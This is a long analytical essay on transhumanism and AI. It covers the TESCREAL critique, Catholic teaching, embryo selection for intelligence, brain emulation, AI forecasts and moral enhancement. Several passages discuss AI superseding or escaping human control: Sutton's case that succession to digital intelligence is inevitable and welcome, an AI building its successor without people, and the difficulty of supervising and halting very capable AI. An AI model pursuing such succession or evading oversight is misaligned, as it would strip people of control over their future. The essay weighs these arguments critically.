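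DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a 2024 paper in which Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build AGI. They answer that the values behind the goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. In the abstract, they write that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people are still widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while companies use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems that have well-defined tasks and can be tested for safety.

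Some of the history supports this objection. Julian Huxley was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, after publishing his essay on transhumanism. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that people with less intellectual talent would have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to arrive long before this mattered. In the 1990s he also sent a transhumanist email list a message that claimed black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised for the message and repudiated it in January 2023.

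An idea's origins do not refute it, however. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression partly to study heredity for eugenic purposes, and researchers who study racial discrimination now use both routinely. People should still check whether the old assumptions remain. One partly survives in the case for smarter alignment researchers, which relies on measuring people in IQ points. But intelligence matters in this argument because of what it might prevent, and the argument does not imply that a clever person's life is worth more than anyone else's.

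The label also groups people who disagree about most of the important questions in AI policy. According to a note accompanying Globaia's summary of the paper, not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all the views it describes, and its claim is about the ideas driving the race to AGI. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, wants a worldwide ban on the technology whose development the label is supposed to explain. He and Gebru disagree about why AGI is dangerous, but both think companies should stop trying to build it. Many of the people trying to build it seem to want money or scientific fame, and would probably continue even if they had never heard of transhumanism.

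### The Catholic Church

The Vatican has published three texts on AI since the start of 2025 that also deal with transhumanism. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by the Vatican's departments for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education, discusses the subject in a long footnote. It distinguishes transhumanists from posthumanists, who expect enhancement to produce beings that are no longer truly human. It argues that both treat the body "more as an obstacle than as an integral part of the person's identity". Catholic teaching holds that a person is an inseparable unity of body and soul, so the body has dignity too.

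This criticism fits people who hope to leave their bodies behind by uploading, but it is less fair to those who want to treat ageing, many of whom like having a body and want to keep it healthy.

The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, unanimously approved the text of *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). It calls the transhumanist search for immortality naive and arrogant, and criticises it for trusting technology too much and thinking too much about the individual. It asks whether the dream of a superhuman future might lead to a subhuman one. But it says that the wish to go beyond oneself belongs to human nature, and warns against resigning ourselves to every limitation. The commission accepts going beyond human limits when this means opening oneself to God, and rejects it when it means replacing or suppressing the human. Its word for the first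 comes from Dante, who used *trasumanar* ("to pass beyond the human") to describe what happens to him in Paradise.

Pope Leo XIV then made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a form of papal teaching with much more authority than either of the earlier texts. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), and the Vatican released it ten days later. In a speech that day, Cardinal Fernández (2026), head of the Church's office for doctrine, welcomed the medical care that new technology makes possible but rejected the ideal of overcoming every limit. Quoting the encyclical, he said that limitation can be a "place where the human person matures and opens up to relationship".

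Non-believers can accept a good deal of this. Many people say that illness or bereavement taught them how much they needed others. That does not mean anyone should stay ill to learn it, and the Church does not say so. It is harder to decide whether ageing is an illness to treat or a limit to accept, and an argument against overcoming "every" limit does not rule out overcoming that one.

Some Christians want to combine the two traditions. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a response to the encyclical from a newsletter for Christian transhumanists, agrees with the Pope that progress must not demand sacrifices from the most vulnerable people. It also quotes his statement that Christians have always believed in a call to self-transcendence, and argues that technology can help people answer that call. One reader asked why the newsletter talks of becoming "more than human" when "more fully human"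 would meet the Church's objection. That suggestion would have appealed to Huxley, who wanted man to remain man.

### Improving people and replacing them

Some people in AI welcome the replacement that the theologians fear. The best known is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He argues that no government or organisation speaks for the whole of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

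Sutton compares the arrival of designed minds to the formation of stars and the origin of life, and has said that people should be proud to have brought it about. In *The future of AI*, a lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) proposed embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He has argued, in a discussion reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Faggella interviewed him in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, part of a podcast series on what would make an AI a "worthy successor" to humanity.

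The four steps do not show that succession is inevitable. Countries with very different governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, so people can restrict a technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good. Transhumanists should readily recognize this, because many people defend death on the grounds that it is inevitable.

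Patel objected that calling the machines our descendants does not settle whether to hand power to them, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have never had much control over the world, and that he thinks its present condition is "pretty bad". But he agreed that any change should be voluntary. By that standard, succession would have to wait until most people wanted it, and there is no sign that they do.

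In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller argued more carefully that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should arrange for humanity to die out so that they could have the planet's resources. On a person-affecting view, this would benefit nobody, since the artificial beings would not exist unless we made them, and it would harm any living people it deprived of something. Someone who thinks new happy lives matter in themselves has to take the argument more seriously, but it still depends on the machines being conscious. Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering, thinks digital computers never will be. If he is right, nobody would be left to enjoy the improved world.

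Most of the transhumanists discussed so far do not want to engineer human beings away. Bostrom argues for haste for the sake of people now alive, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban on developing superintelligence because they expect it to replace us. Musk has said that Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side against machines. The theological commission also distinguishes transhumanism, which it describes as centred on human beings, from posthumanism, which it says, strictly understood, rejects that focus.

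Enhancement could also leave no recognisable humans after a thousand years, if everyone changed a little each century. But people would have chosen each step and could have stopped, whereas a successor that takes over the world's resources could do so without anyone's consent.

### Bodies and societies

In 2003 American regulators approved growth hormone for healthy children among the shortest 1.2 per cent for their age. A later study estimated that treatment cost about $100,000 per child and added around two inches. Short children suffer mainly because other people tease them and later prefer taller colleagues and partners. The injections may help an individual child, but there will always be a shortest 1.2 per cent, however many children have them.

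In a racist country, parents could spare a child some suffering by choosing lighter skin, even though the fault is in the country. They might be right that their own child would be happier, but each family's choice could make things worse for the remaining dark-skinned children and weaken the demand for change. Critics suspect that transhumanists make the same mistake on a much larger scale by changing people to solve problems in society.

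The criticism does not apply to every harm. Tom Shakespeare, a British sociologist with a form of dwarfism, has criticised other disability scholars for blaming society for nearly all the disadvantages of disability. Chronic pain and dementia would still cause suffering in a perfectly fair country. The same is true of most deaths from ageing, because no social reform would give a ninety-year-old the heart of a thirty-year-old. But biology does not explain most of the gap in lifespan between rich and poor American men. Governments could narrow that gap with existing measures, which might add more years to poor American men's lives than any drug now in trials.

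TIME reports that Gebru's institute also studies the badly paid workers the AI industry depends on, many of them in poorer countries. Their treatment is one harm of AI that has nothing to do with the limits of the human brain.

The danger from superintelligence is also partly a social problem. People might be too slow to supervise one and not clever enough to align it, but these weaknesses become deadly only if someone builds it. Musk's plan to speed up the human brain takes the machine's arrival as given and changes people instead. Yudkowsky and Soares are less open to this criticism because they would stop the AI companies first and enhance people afterwards. If governments could keep a ban in place indefinitely, nobody would need to be smarter to survive AI, and parents could consider only their children when deciding about enhancement.

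## Whether enhancement or emulation could arrive before superintelligence

Enhanced researchers or uploads could help with alignment only if they arrived before superintelligence, or if governments held AI back until they did. Among the technologies that might produce them, only embryo selection is already on sale. Live Science (2026) names four companies that rank embryos by genetic scores for traits from heart disease to intelligence. Brain implants are in human trials, but they restore lost abilities, and nobody knows when one might make a healthy person more intelligent.

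### How much embryo selection can add

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and place one or two of the resulting embryos in the womb. Before the transfer, a clinic can take a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence, which adds up thousands of tiny genetic effects. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Parents who want a cleverer child can pick the embryo with the highest score.

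On average, this beats picking an embryo at random by

gain = lead of the best of n embryos × accuracy of the score × spread among siblings.

The spread is the standard deviation of the genetic part of IQ among one couple's possible children. A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the average, and for IQ in the whole population it is 15 points. The lead is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n embryos exceeds the couple's mean, on average. Accuracy runs from 0, for a useless score, to 1, for a score that ranks the embryos perfectly.

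In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos. This follows if inherited differences account for half of the variance in IQ and half of that inherited variance lies within families, since 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5. The best of ten embryos is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so selecting with a perfectly accurate score would add 1.54 × 1 × 7.5, or about 11.5 IQ points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about Shulman and Bostrom's simulation of ten million couples, compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. A score with an accuracy of 0.4 would add 4.6 points.

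Scores were much worse than that in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019), which tested the idea on real DNA. Its score explained only 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. The study paired up people from a group of 919 young Greek men, ignoring sex, and simulated ten embryos for each of 500 pairs. The best of ten embryos came out about 3 points above the average, and the best of five about 2.5. Five is more realistic because a typical IVF cycle yields three to eight usable embryos. The real gain would be smaller still, since the top embryo often fails to become a baby and the parents have to use the next one.

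An average is also a poor guide to how a particular child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues estimated the result if average parents chose among ten embryos using a much better score, one that explained 15 per cent of the variance. They assumed that the score and the parents' IQs together captured everything inherited about intelligence. The chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, but 95 per cent of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about a quarter would be below 100. The team also looked at 28 large families with grown children, this time using height, which is easier to predict. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five, as Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports.

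### A better score

Genetic prediction has improved since 2019. In 2026 researchers whose company sells an intelligence score published a test of it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 736 pairs of American children. Siblings are the right people to test because parents selecting an embryo are choosing among siblings. A score can look accurate among strangers partly because it reflects differences in family wealth or ancestry, which don't help distinguish between siblings. For example, the leading score for years of education explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings, according to UC Davis.

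The new intelligence score lost much less. Its correlation with British test results was 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 within families. Lin and colleagues had reported a bigger drop in other data in 2025. The British test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so it measures intelligence poorly. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated a within-family correlation of about 0.45 for the two groups combined.

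Siblings' scores vary only about 0.707 times as much as strangers' scores, so one standard deviation of the score among siblings is worth 0.448 × 0.707 × 15, or about 4.75 IQ points. The equivalent for a perfect score is 7.5 points, so the accuracy in the formula is about 0.63. The table gives the average gain in IQ points.

| Embryos | Lead | Perfect score | Accuracy 0.4 | New score, as corrected |
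|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 7.5 | 11.9 |

The last column warrants caution because the company kept its method secret, even though all three of the journal's reviewers had asked for the details and one wanted the paper rejected without them. The sibling results also come from people of European ancestry, and such scores usually predict much less well for people of other ancestries.

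The estimated gain also depends on the size of the correction for noise in the test. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay by a geneticist, calculates that no score built from common genetic variants could gain more than about 6 points from ten embryos. It relies on a sibling study in which such variants explained at most 14 per cent of the variance in test results. Without the correction, the new score explains nearly 13 per cent and would gain 5.8 points, which is already close to the essay's limit. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to make the correction. Doing so is reasonable, because choosing an embryo would change the child's ability and not just her answers to 13 questions, but it assumes that everything else the test picks up is random. An older analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the limit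 at 9 points, using estimates from unrelated people.

If a gain of 7 points shifted the whole range of outcomes upwards, about 6 in 1,000 selected children would have an IQ above 145, compared with about 1.3 in 1,000 otherwise. But this would produce many more brilliant researchers only if millions of families used the technology. British law currently allows embryo screening only to prevent serious inherited disease, as Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* notes.

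### Getting to 30 points

Choosing once among a couple's embryos cannot produce the gains of 30 to 50 points that Benson-Tilsen wants. Even with a perfect score, a gain of 30 points would require an embryo four standard deviations above the couple's average, which means choosing from nearly 20,000 embryos. With the new score, it would take billions.

The first obstacle is the supply of eggs, because each round of IVF requires hormone injections and a minor operation and yields only a few. Scientists hope to grow eggs from ordinary cells, such as skin cells, using a technique called in vitro gametogenesis. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, one of the four companies, calls this a priority for the field, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten would raise the gain from the new score to about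 12 points.

Lab-grown eggs and sperm would matter more because they would let people repeat the selection. Shulman and Bostrom described a cycle in which a laboratory selects the best embryos, turns their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and crosses these to make new embryos. They thought the eggs and sperm might mature in six months or less. If each round added 7.3 points, five rounds would add more than 36 in perhaps three years, with no one born in between. *New Paper*, from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, suggested that, apart from emulation, this might be the only way to amplify intelligence enough to change the odds on safe AI.

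Expecting five full-sized gains is optimistic. Each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs, and crossing relatives brings out harmful recessive genes. The laboratory would therefore have to start with many donors, which would make the resulting child less closely related to the couple who raised her and deter many people. The scores are also calibrated on ordinary people, and nobody knows whether thousands of small effects still add up when almost all of them act in the same direction.

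Within the ordinary range, the side effects look mild or even good. In the 2026 study, siblings with higher scores also had more education, slightly better self-rated health and less neuroticism. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a stranger finding from an analysis of UK Biobank. Genetic variants associated with higher intelligence in people who inherited them tended to be associated with lower intelligence in children whose parents carried the variants but did not pass them on. The essay suggests that a hidden flaw in the data is more likely than a real effect. Either way, the lack of an explanation is a concern for anyone planning to run the process five times in a row.

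EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical barrier, and nobody has demonstrated this step in humans. Katsuhiko Hayashi and his colleagues in Japan produced healthy mice from such eggs in 2016. In 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon instead moved the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs. After fertilisation, about 9 per cent of these grew into early embryos, but they had the wrong chromosomes and could not have become healthy babies. Repeated selection would make such errors harder to catch, because several generations would be created in the laboratory before the birth of a child could reveal them.

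Gene editing would avoid the need for large numbers of embryos, since it changes the DNA of whichever embryo the parents have. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and he went to prison for it. He had targeted one gene, but intelligence involves thousands of variants. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 30 points would take 150 successful edits with no serious mistakes. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can predict well using variants that sit near the causal ones on the chromosome, but editing those would do nothing. Anomaly told SynBioBeta that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

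### Twenty years of childhood

Benson-Tilsen has guessed that, with $200 million to $1 billion in funding, scientists might have a method for large gains within five to ten years. If so, the first babies might be born between 2032 and 2037. They would turn twenty between 2052 and 2057, when most mathematicians and computer scientists their age would not yet have done any research. Some very gifted people start earlier, but even they need time to learn what others have already tried.

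This schedule includes no delay for caution. Regulators might reasonably want to see a generation with modest changes reach adulthood in good health before permitting large ones. That would push the first adults with large gains into the 2070s.

Benson-Tilsen argues in his *FAQ* that enhancing people who are already researchers would probably take just as long. Scientists can study billions of living people to learn which genes go with intelligence, but they have no comparable source of data on treatments that might make an adult brain cleverer. Each test of a treatment would take months or years and produce a handful of results. Animal tests are little help, because nobody has a good way to tell whether a treatment that makes mice cleverer would do the same for humans. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility they had in childhood, and the skull and the blood–brain barrier keep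 most treatments out.

Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody should put the chance of dangerous AI arriving within 15 years above about 80 per cent, in reply to people who expect it before any enhanced children could grow up. He thinks current AI systems are good at tasks for which people have left plenty of examples, and that they gained these abilities largely by copying the results of human thought. They need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, and he thinks they are weak at inventing useful concepts. AI already writes much of the code in AI research, but he doubts that writing code was ever the main obstacle to finding the ideas that are still missing.

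A reader of the *FAQ* objected that newer training methods do more than teach models to copy. Developers can give a model a problem they don't know how to solve and a way to check the answer, and the model can find methods that no person has shown it. By 2026 leading models were producing strong technical results in this way, which is evidence against the view that they mainly imitate. The reader still expected progress to be slow for some years, because each new set of skills arrives only with the next model. Benson-Tilsen is right that fast recent progress does not prove that the remaining steps are short. But his argument supports being unsure when superintelligence will arrive, and someone who is unsure should also take seriously the possibility that it could arrive in five years.

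He also points out that, if enhancement is what will eventually make the world safe, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as extending a pause in AI by a year. This is true no matter when AI arrives.

### Scanning a brain

An upload would start with an adult's knowledge, so it would not need to grow up. To make one, scientists would have to record the structure of a particular brain and know the rules by which its cells respond to signals and change over time. The structure without the rules would be like a complete circuit diagram that doesn't show what any component does.

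A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined at some 170 trillion synapses, the points where one cell passes signals to another. To follow every connection, a microscope has to pick out details about 15 millionths of a millimetre across. No scanner can do this in a living head, so scientists have to preserve the brain, cut it up and image the pieces.

Electron microscopes can resolve enough detail, but scanning a mouse brain with one would take about 80 years at present speeds. A human brain is 2,400 times bigger, so it would take one microscope roughly 190,000 years and cost something like $100 billion. A cheaper method soaks the tissue in a gel that swells to many times its size, after which an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. This method can also show which molecules are present, which electron microscopes mostly cannot. A rough estimate from 2026 is that 16,000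 such light microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. Their parts would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, and the laboratory would need 1,000 to 2,000 staff to prepare the tissue. But the estimate assumes the best method of preparing tissue can be combined with much faster optics, and nobody has yet made the two work together at the necessary resolution.

Computers then have to trace each cell through the images, and people have to correct their mistakes. In a one-cubic-millimetre sample of human cortex, these corrections took experts more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. AI is already reducing this work quickly, so this step is the least likely to cause a long delay.

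The greatest risk is recording the wrong things. If researchers learned afterwards that some molecule they had not stained for was essential, they could not scan the brain again, because it would be gone. So they would want to scan and emulate at least one mouse first, and probably several.

### Learning the rules

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for nearly forty years, but nobody has emulated the worm. Davy Deng, who works on the problem at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole worm's brain activity as it moves. The most advanced simulated worm can wriggle forwards realistically, but it cannot learn because its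 connections never change, and it does not represent any individual worm.

Scientists understand the brain's fastest processes best. They have known for decades how an electrical pulse travels along a cell, but memory and learning depend on changes in the connections between cells over hours and days. Measuring those changes would require observing the same synapse repeatedly in a working brain, and microscopes with enough resolution destroy the synapse the first time they image it.

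Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and examine their molecules at different times. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the scan. Nobody knows how many measurements they would need, or whether neurons in a dish change the way neurons in a brain do.

### The simulated fly

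Some of the recent excitement about emulation comes from research on fruit flies. In 2024, after six years of work, hundreds of scientists, with help from AI and volunteers, finished mapping a fruit fly's brain, which is about the size of a poppy seed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and described it as a whole brain emulation in a virtual body.

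Eon's video is impressive, but it does not show that anyone has uploaded a fly. The map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, which contains most of the circuits that coordinate its legs. In the demonstration, other software controlled the legs once the brain model had signalled roughly what the fly should do. The brain model treated neurons as simple, nearly identical units, and it could not learn. A convincing test would compare the simulation's behaviour with that of the particular fly that was mapped, or at least put the simulation in situations its makers had not chosen.

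Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that early attempts to infer what neurons do from their wiring show some promise, but that a whole brain would be the real challenge because scientists do not know what most of its circuits are for. Her colleague Jeffrey Brown said that researchers have not agreed on how accurate an emulation would have to be.

In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists in *PLOS ONE*. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to read memories from a preserved brain, but there was little agreement about exactly which features matter. The median respondent gave a chance of about 40 per cent that a preserved brain would contain enough information to emulate its owner. The median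 predicted dates for emulation were about 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The three researchers all work on preserving brains or argue for it, so they had no obvious reason to want such a distant date for humans.

People who work on emulation are more hopeful. Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, wrote in an accompanying article that the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. He thought a human emulation might follow by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He called this optimistic. It depends on someone first emulating a much smaller brain, and he thought the human date could easily be 20 to 50 years too early. His estimate also seems to be for a generic human brain with fixed connections, which would be no use for preserving a trusted person's character or for doing research.

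Even the date given for a mouse emulation looks early. Researchers quoted by the McGovern Institute expect mapping the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years, and scientists would still have to turn the map into an emulation. However, fewer than 500 people in the world work on emulation, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Funding on the scale of the AI industry's would probably bring the dates forward, though it would take years to train enough people to spend it well.

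### What an upload would cost to run

The first uploads would be very expensive workers. Each would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the specialised chips that AI companies use, according to the same 2026 estimate, mostly because storing the details of so many synapses takes a lot of memory. Renting that many chips currently costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At $40,000 an hour, running one upload around the clock for a year would cost $350 million. One per cent of the AI chips likely to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 50 uploads.

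Uploads would also be limited to about five times human speed, because the chips have to exchange signals after each tiny step of the simulation. That is far short of the thousandfold speed-up in Anna Salamon's example. The largest simulation so far, in 2024, used 14,000 chips to model 86 billion simplified neurons and ran about 120 times slower than a real brain.

Better methods could greatly reduce the computing needed for emulation. By some estimates, the brain's useful work takes about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed simulation does. But an emulation that used less computing would have to leave things out, and it would be hard to tell whether those things had mattered to the person's judgement.

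### Forecasts for advanced AI

Forecasts of AI made in 2026 differ by decades, partly because they predict different events. In May The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast in July for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's June report on its panel of experts gave much later dates. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, in 2047. But the panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires an AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

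| Event | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| AI builds its successor without people (Clark, 60% chance) | By the end of 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | 2032 |
| AGI on a demanding definition (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2047 to 2050 |
| First human emulation (Schons, optimistic) | Late 2040s |
| First twenty-year-olds with large genetic gains (if a method is ready in 5 to 10 years) | 2052 to 2057 |
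| First human emulation (median neuroscientist) | About 2125 |

Superintelligence could follow any of the first three events within months, or take another decade. If Clark's or Metaculus's forecast is roughly right, neither enhanced adults nor uploads will be ready in time. On the slow forecast they could be, but only if the optimistic dates for them hold and superintelligence arrives some years after AGI. The slow forecast may be too slow, since the Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

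Clark works for a company that sells AI, and Metaculus forecasters can all be wrong at once. Still, the comparison does not depend on trusting them much. Someone who gave the fast forecasts only a one in three chance of being right would still have to plan for the possibility that AGI arrives while today's toddlers are in primary school.

### What a pause or better biology would change

A halt to AI development that began in 2030 would have to last more than 20 years for ordinary science to produce the first genetically enhanced adults, and perhaps a century for it to produce uploads, if the neuroscientists are right. If the halt had a 3 per cent chance of breaking down each year, which would be remarkably stable for an agreement between rivals, it would have a slightly less than even chance of lasting 25 years.

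AI could speed up biological research. Programs well short of superintelligence already help to trace neurons, and they might also help scientists to grow eggs or work out which genetic variants matter. But children would still take as long to grow up, so if AI produced a safe and complete method for large genetic gains in 2032, the first people to benefit would turn twenty in about 2053. A drug or gene therapy for adults would avoid this delay, but researchers would have to discover one and then test it on volunteers for months or years to learn whether it worked.

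Very capable AI would make much more difference to emulation. The 2026 estimate assumes an AI better than any human scientist, starting from today's knowledge. Cells would still take months to grow in dishes, chemicals would take weeks to soak into a brain, and the AI would still need to check its methods on a mouse. Learning the rules might take 3 to 12 months, testing on mice 2 to 4, and scanning a human 2 to 4 more, so the first upload would take 7 to 20 months if all goes well. Uploads could then arrive almost two decades before the first enhanced children grew up, though without such AI, genetic enhancement would probably come first, as Benson-Tilsen expects.

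But an AI able to do this would be the kind of AI that uploads were supposed to help people control. Its developers would have to stop advancing it, trust it with an extremely delicate biological project, and keep everyone else from going further until the uploads had done their work. If this halt had a one in twelve chance of collapsing each month, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting a year.

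Spending on emulation before then would help little, because such an AI could quickly redo most of the research people had done in the meantime. By the same estimate, $100 million spent now would shorten the wait for uploads after AGI by about a week. Money for genetic research is more likely to help, because a child born a year sooner would be a year older when her abilities were needed, and an AI couldn't make up that year later.

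## Whether enhanced or uploaded people would be safer holders of power than AI

If enhanced researchers or uploads arrived before superintelligence, they would be the most capable minds in the world, and everyone else would have to trust them. The plans to create them assume that a mind that starts out human will stay humane as it gains power. History gives some reason to doubt this, even for people whose brains have not been altered. Robert Mugabe spent ten years in detention for opposing white minority rule in Rhodesia. He then ruled Zimbabwe for 37 years, and his soldiers killed thousands of civilians.

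### Where uploads resemble people and where they resemble AI

The main reason to prefer a human is still that most people already care about others, and an AI might not. But roughly one adult in a hundred is a psychopath by the strictest clinical test, and people who seek power are not a random sample of adults.

A biologically enhanced person changes slowly, and her character at forty is usually recognisable at fifty. An engineer, however, could edit an upload in an afternoon, much as developers can retrain an AI in weeks.

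Unlike biological people, uploads and AI could both be copied. In a seminar titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) argued that any software able to replace human workers would be cheap to copy and would then face similar evolutionary pressures whether it began as a brain or as a program.

Laws are also easier to enforce against someone with a body. The police can arrest an enhanced scientist, who also needs colleagues, food and sleep, but seizing one copy of an upload achieves little if another is running abroad.

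An enhanced human therefore differs from an AI in all these respects, but an upload's only clear difference is its starting values, so the case for trusting uploads depends almost entirely on whether those values last.

### Greater ability with the same motives

Even modest enhancement could be dangerous if it improved people's abilities but not their motives. Savulescu, who thinks parents should select the child with the best prospects, made this argument with the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson in a 2008 paper and a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) explain that human morality evolved when people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know one another and had tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. A few states can now destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect biological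 weapons, nanotechnology, AI and cyberterrorism to give perhaps millions of people similar power this century.

They also think it is much easier to harm than to help. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many.

A hypothetical example shows why a few bad people matter so much in this argument. Suppose 10,000 people could each cause a global catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them will do so within ten years is about 63 per cent. If cognitive enhancement gave 100,000 people the means, a catastrophe within ten years would be almost certain. If a treatment made each of the original 10,000 half as likely to act, the chance would still be 39 per cent.

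Persson and Savulescu therefore call for moral enhancement by drugs, genetic changes or other biological means, alongside ordinary moral education. In 2008 they wrote that any safe and effective method should be compulsory, because the people who most need it are least likely to volunteer.

The British philosopher John Harris rejected most of this. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he denied that harming people is easier than helping them, citing the eradication of smallpox and a passenger who helped to stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009. Persson and Savulescu replied, more convincingly, that the passenger happened to be in the right place. They added that the final smallpox campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, while someone could spread the virus through the world's airports far more quickly.

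Harris is more convincing about mistakes. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees's worry that in a closely connected world, foolish people could cause a disaster without meaning any harm. A kind and brilliant researcher who wrongly believed she had solved alignment would be as dangerous as a wicked one, and making her kinder would not reduce the danger.

He also objected that if cognitive enhancement were held back until moral enhancement was ready, people would die whom cleverer scientists could have saved. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that waiting would delay moral enhancement too. Persson and Savulescu say they never proposed waiting and want both kinds of research.

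### Freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection to moral enhancement is that a treatment that made bad behaviour impossible would take away people's freedom. He thinks people are free partly because they can know what is right and fail to do it. Laws and arguments give them reasons to behave well without removing that choice. Persson and Savulescu answer that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the kindest people do now. A decent person who cannot bring herself to torture a child is still considered free.

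The two sides later argued about the "God Machine", an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) argues that the machine would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies taking away the rest. *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) questions whether anything that denies people the chance to choose to be good can count as moral enhancement.

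The objection has little force against an alignment researcher who volunteers for treatment, since she is using her freedom to decide what kind of person to be. It is much stronger against treating a whole population. Compulsion also raises a practical problem. *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014), from the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, points out that the people designing the programme would have the same moral faults it was meant to cure. Whoever controlled a God Machine would also have more power than any dictator in history.

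### What drugs can do so far

In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) took moral enhancement to mean giving oneself better motives. Some existing drugs seem to affect moral feelings. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* lists several candidates, including propranolol, a heart drug that may reduce unconscious racial bias, and common antidepressants that may make people fairer and more cooperative.

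In a placebo-controlled trial with 180 adults, reported in *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin increased guilt and shame about deliberate harm and made people less willing to approve of harming someone for a greater good. But the trial measured reactions to imaginary situations, and the second effect is not obviously an improvement. For example, a president who refused to shoot down a hijacked airliner heading for a full stadium might be a better or worse person than one who gave the order.

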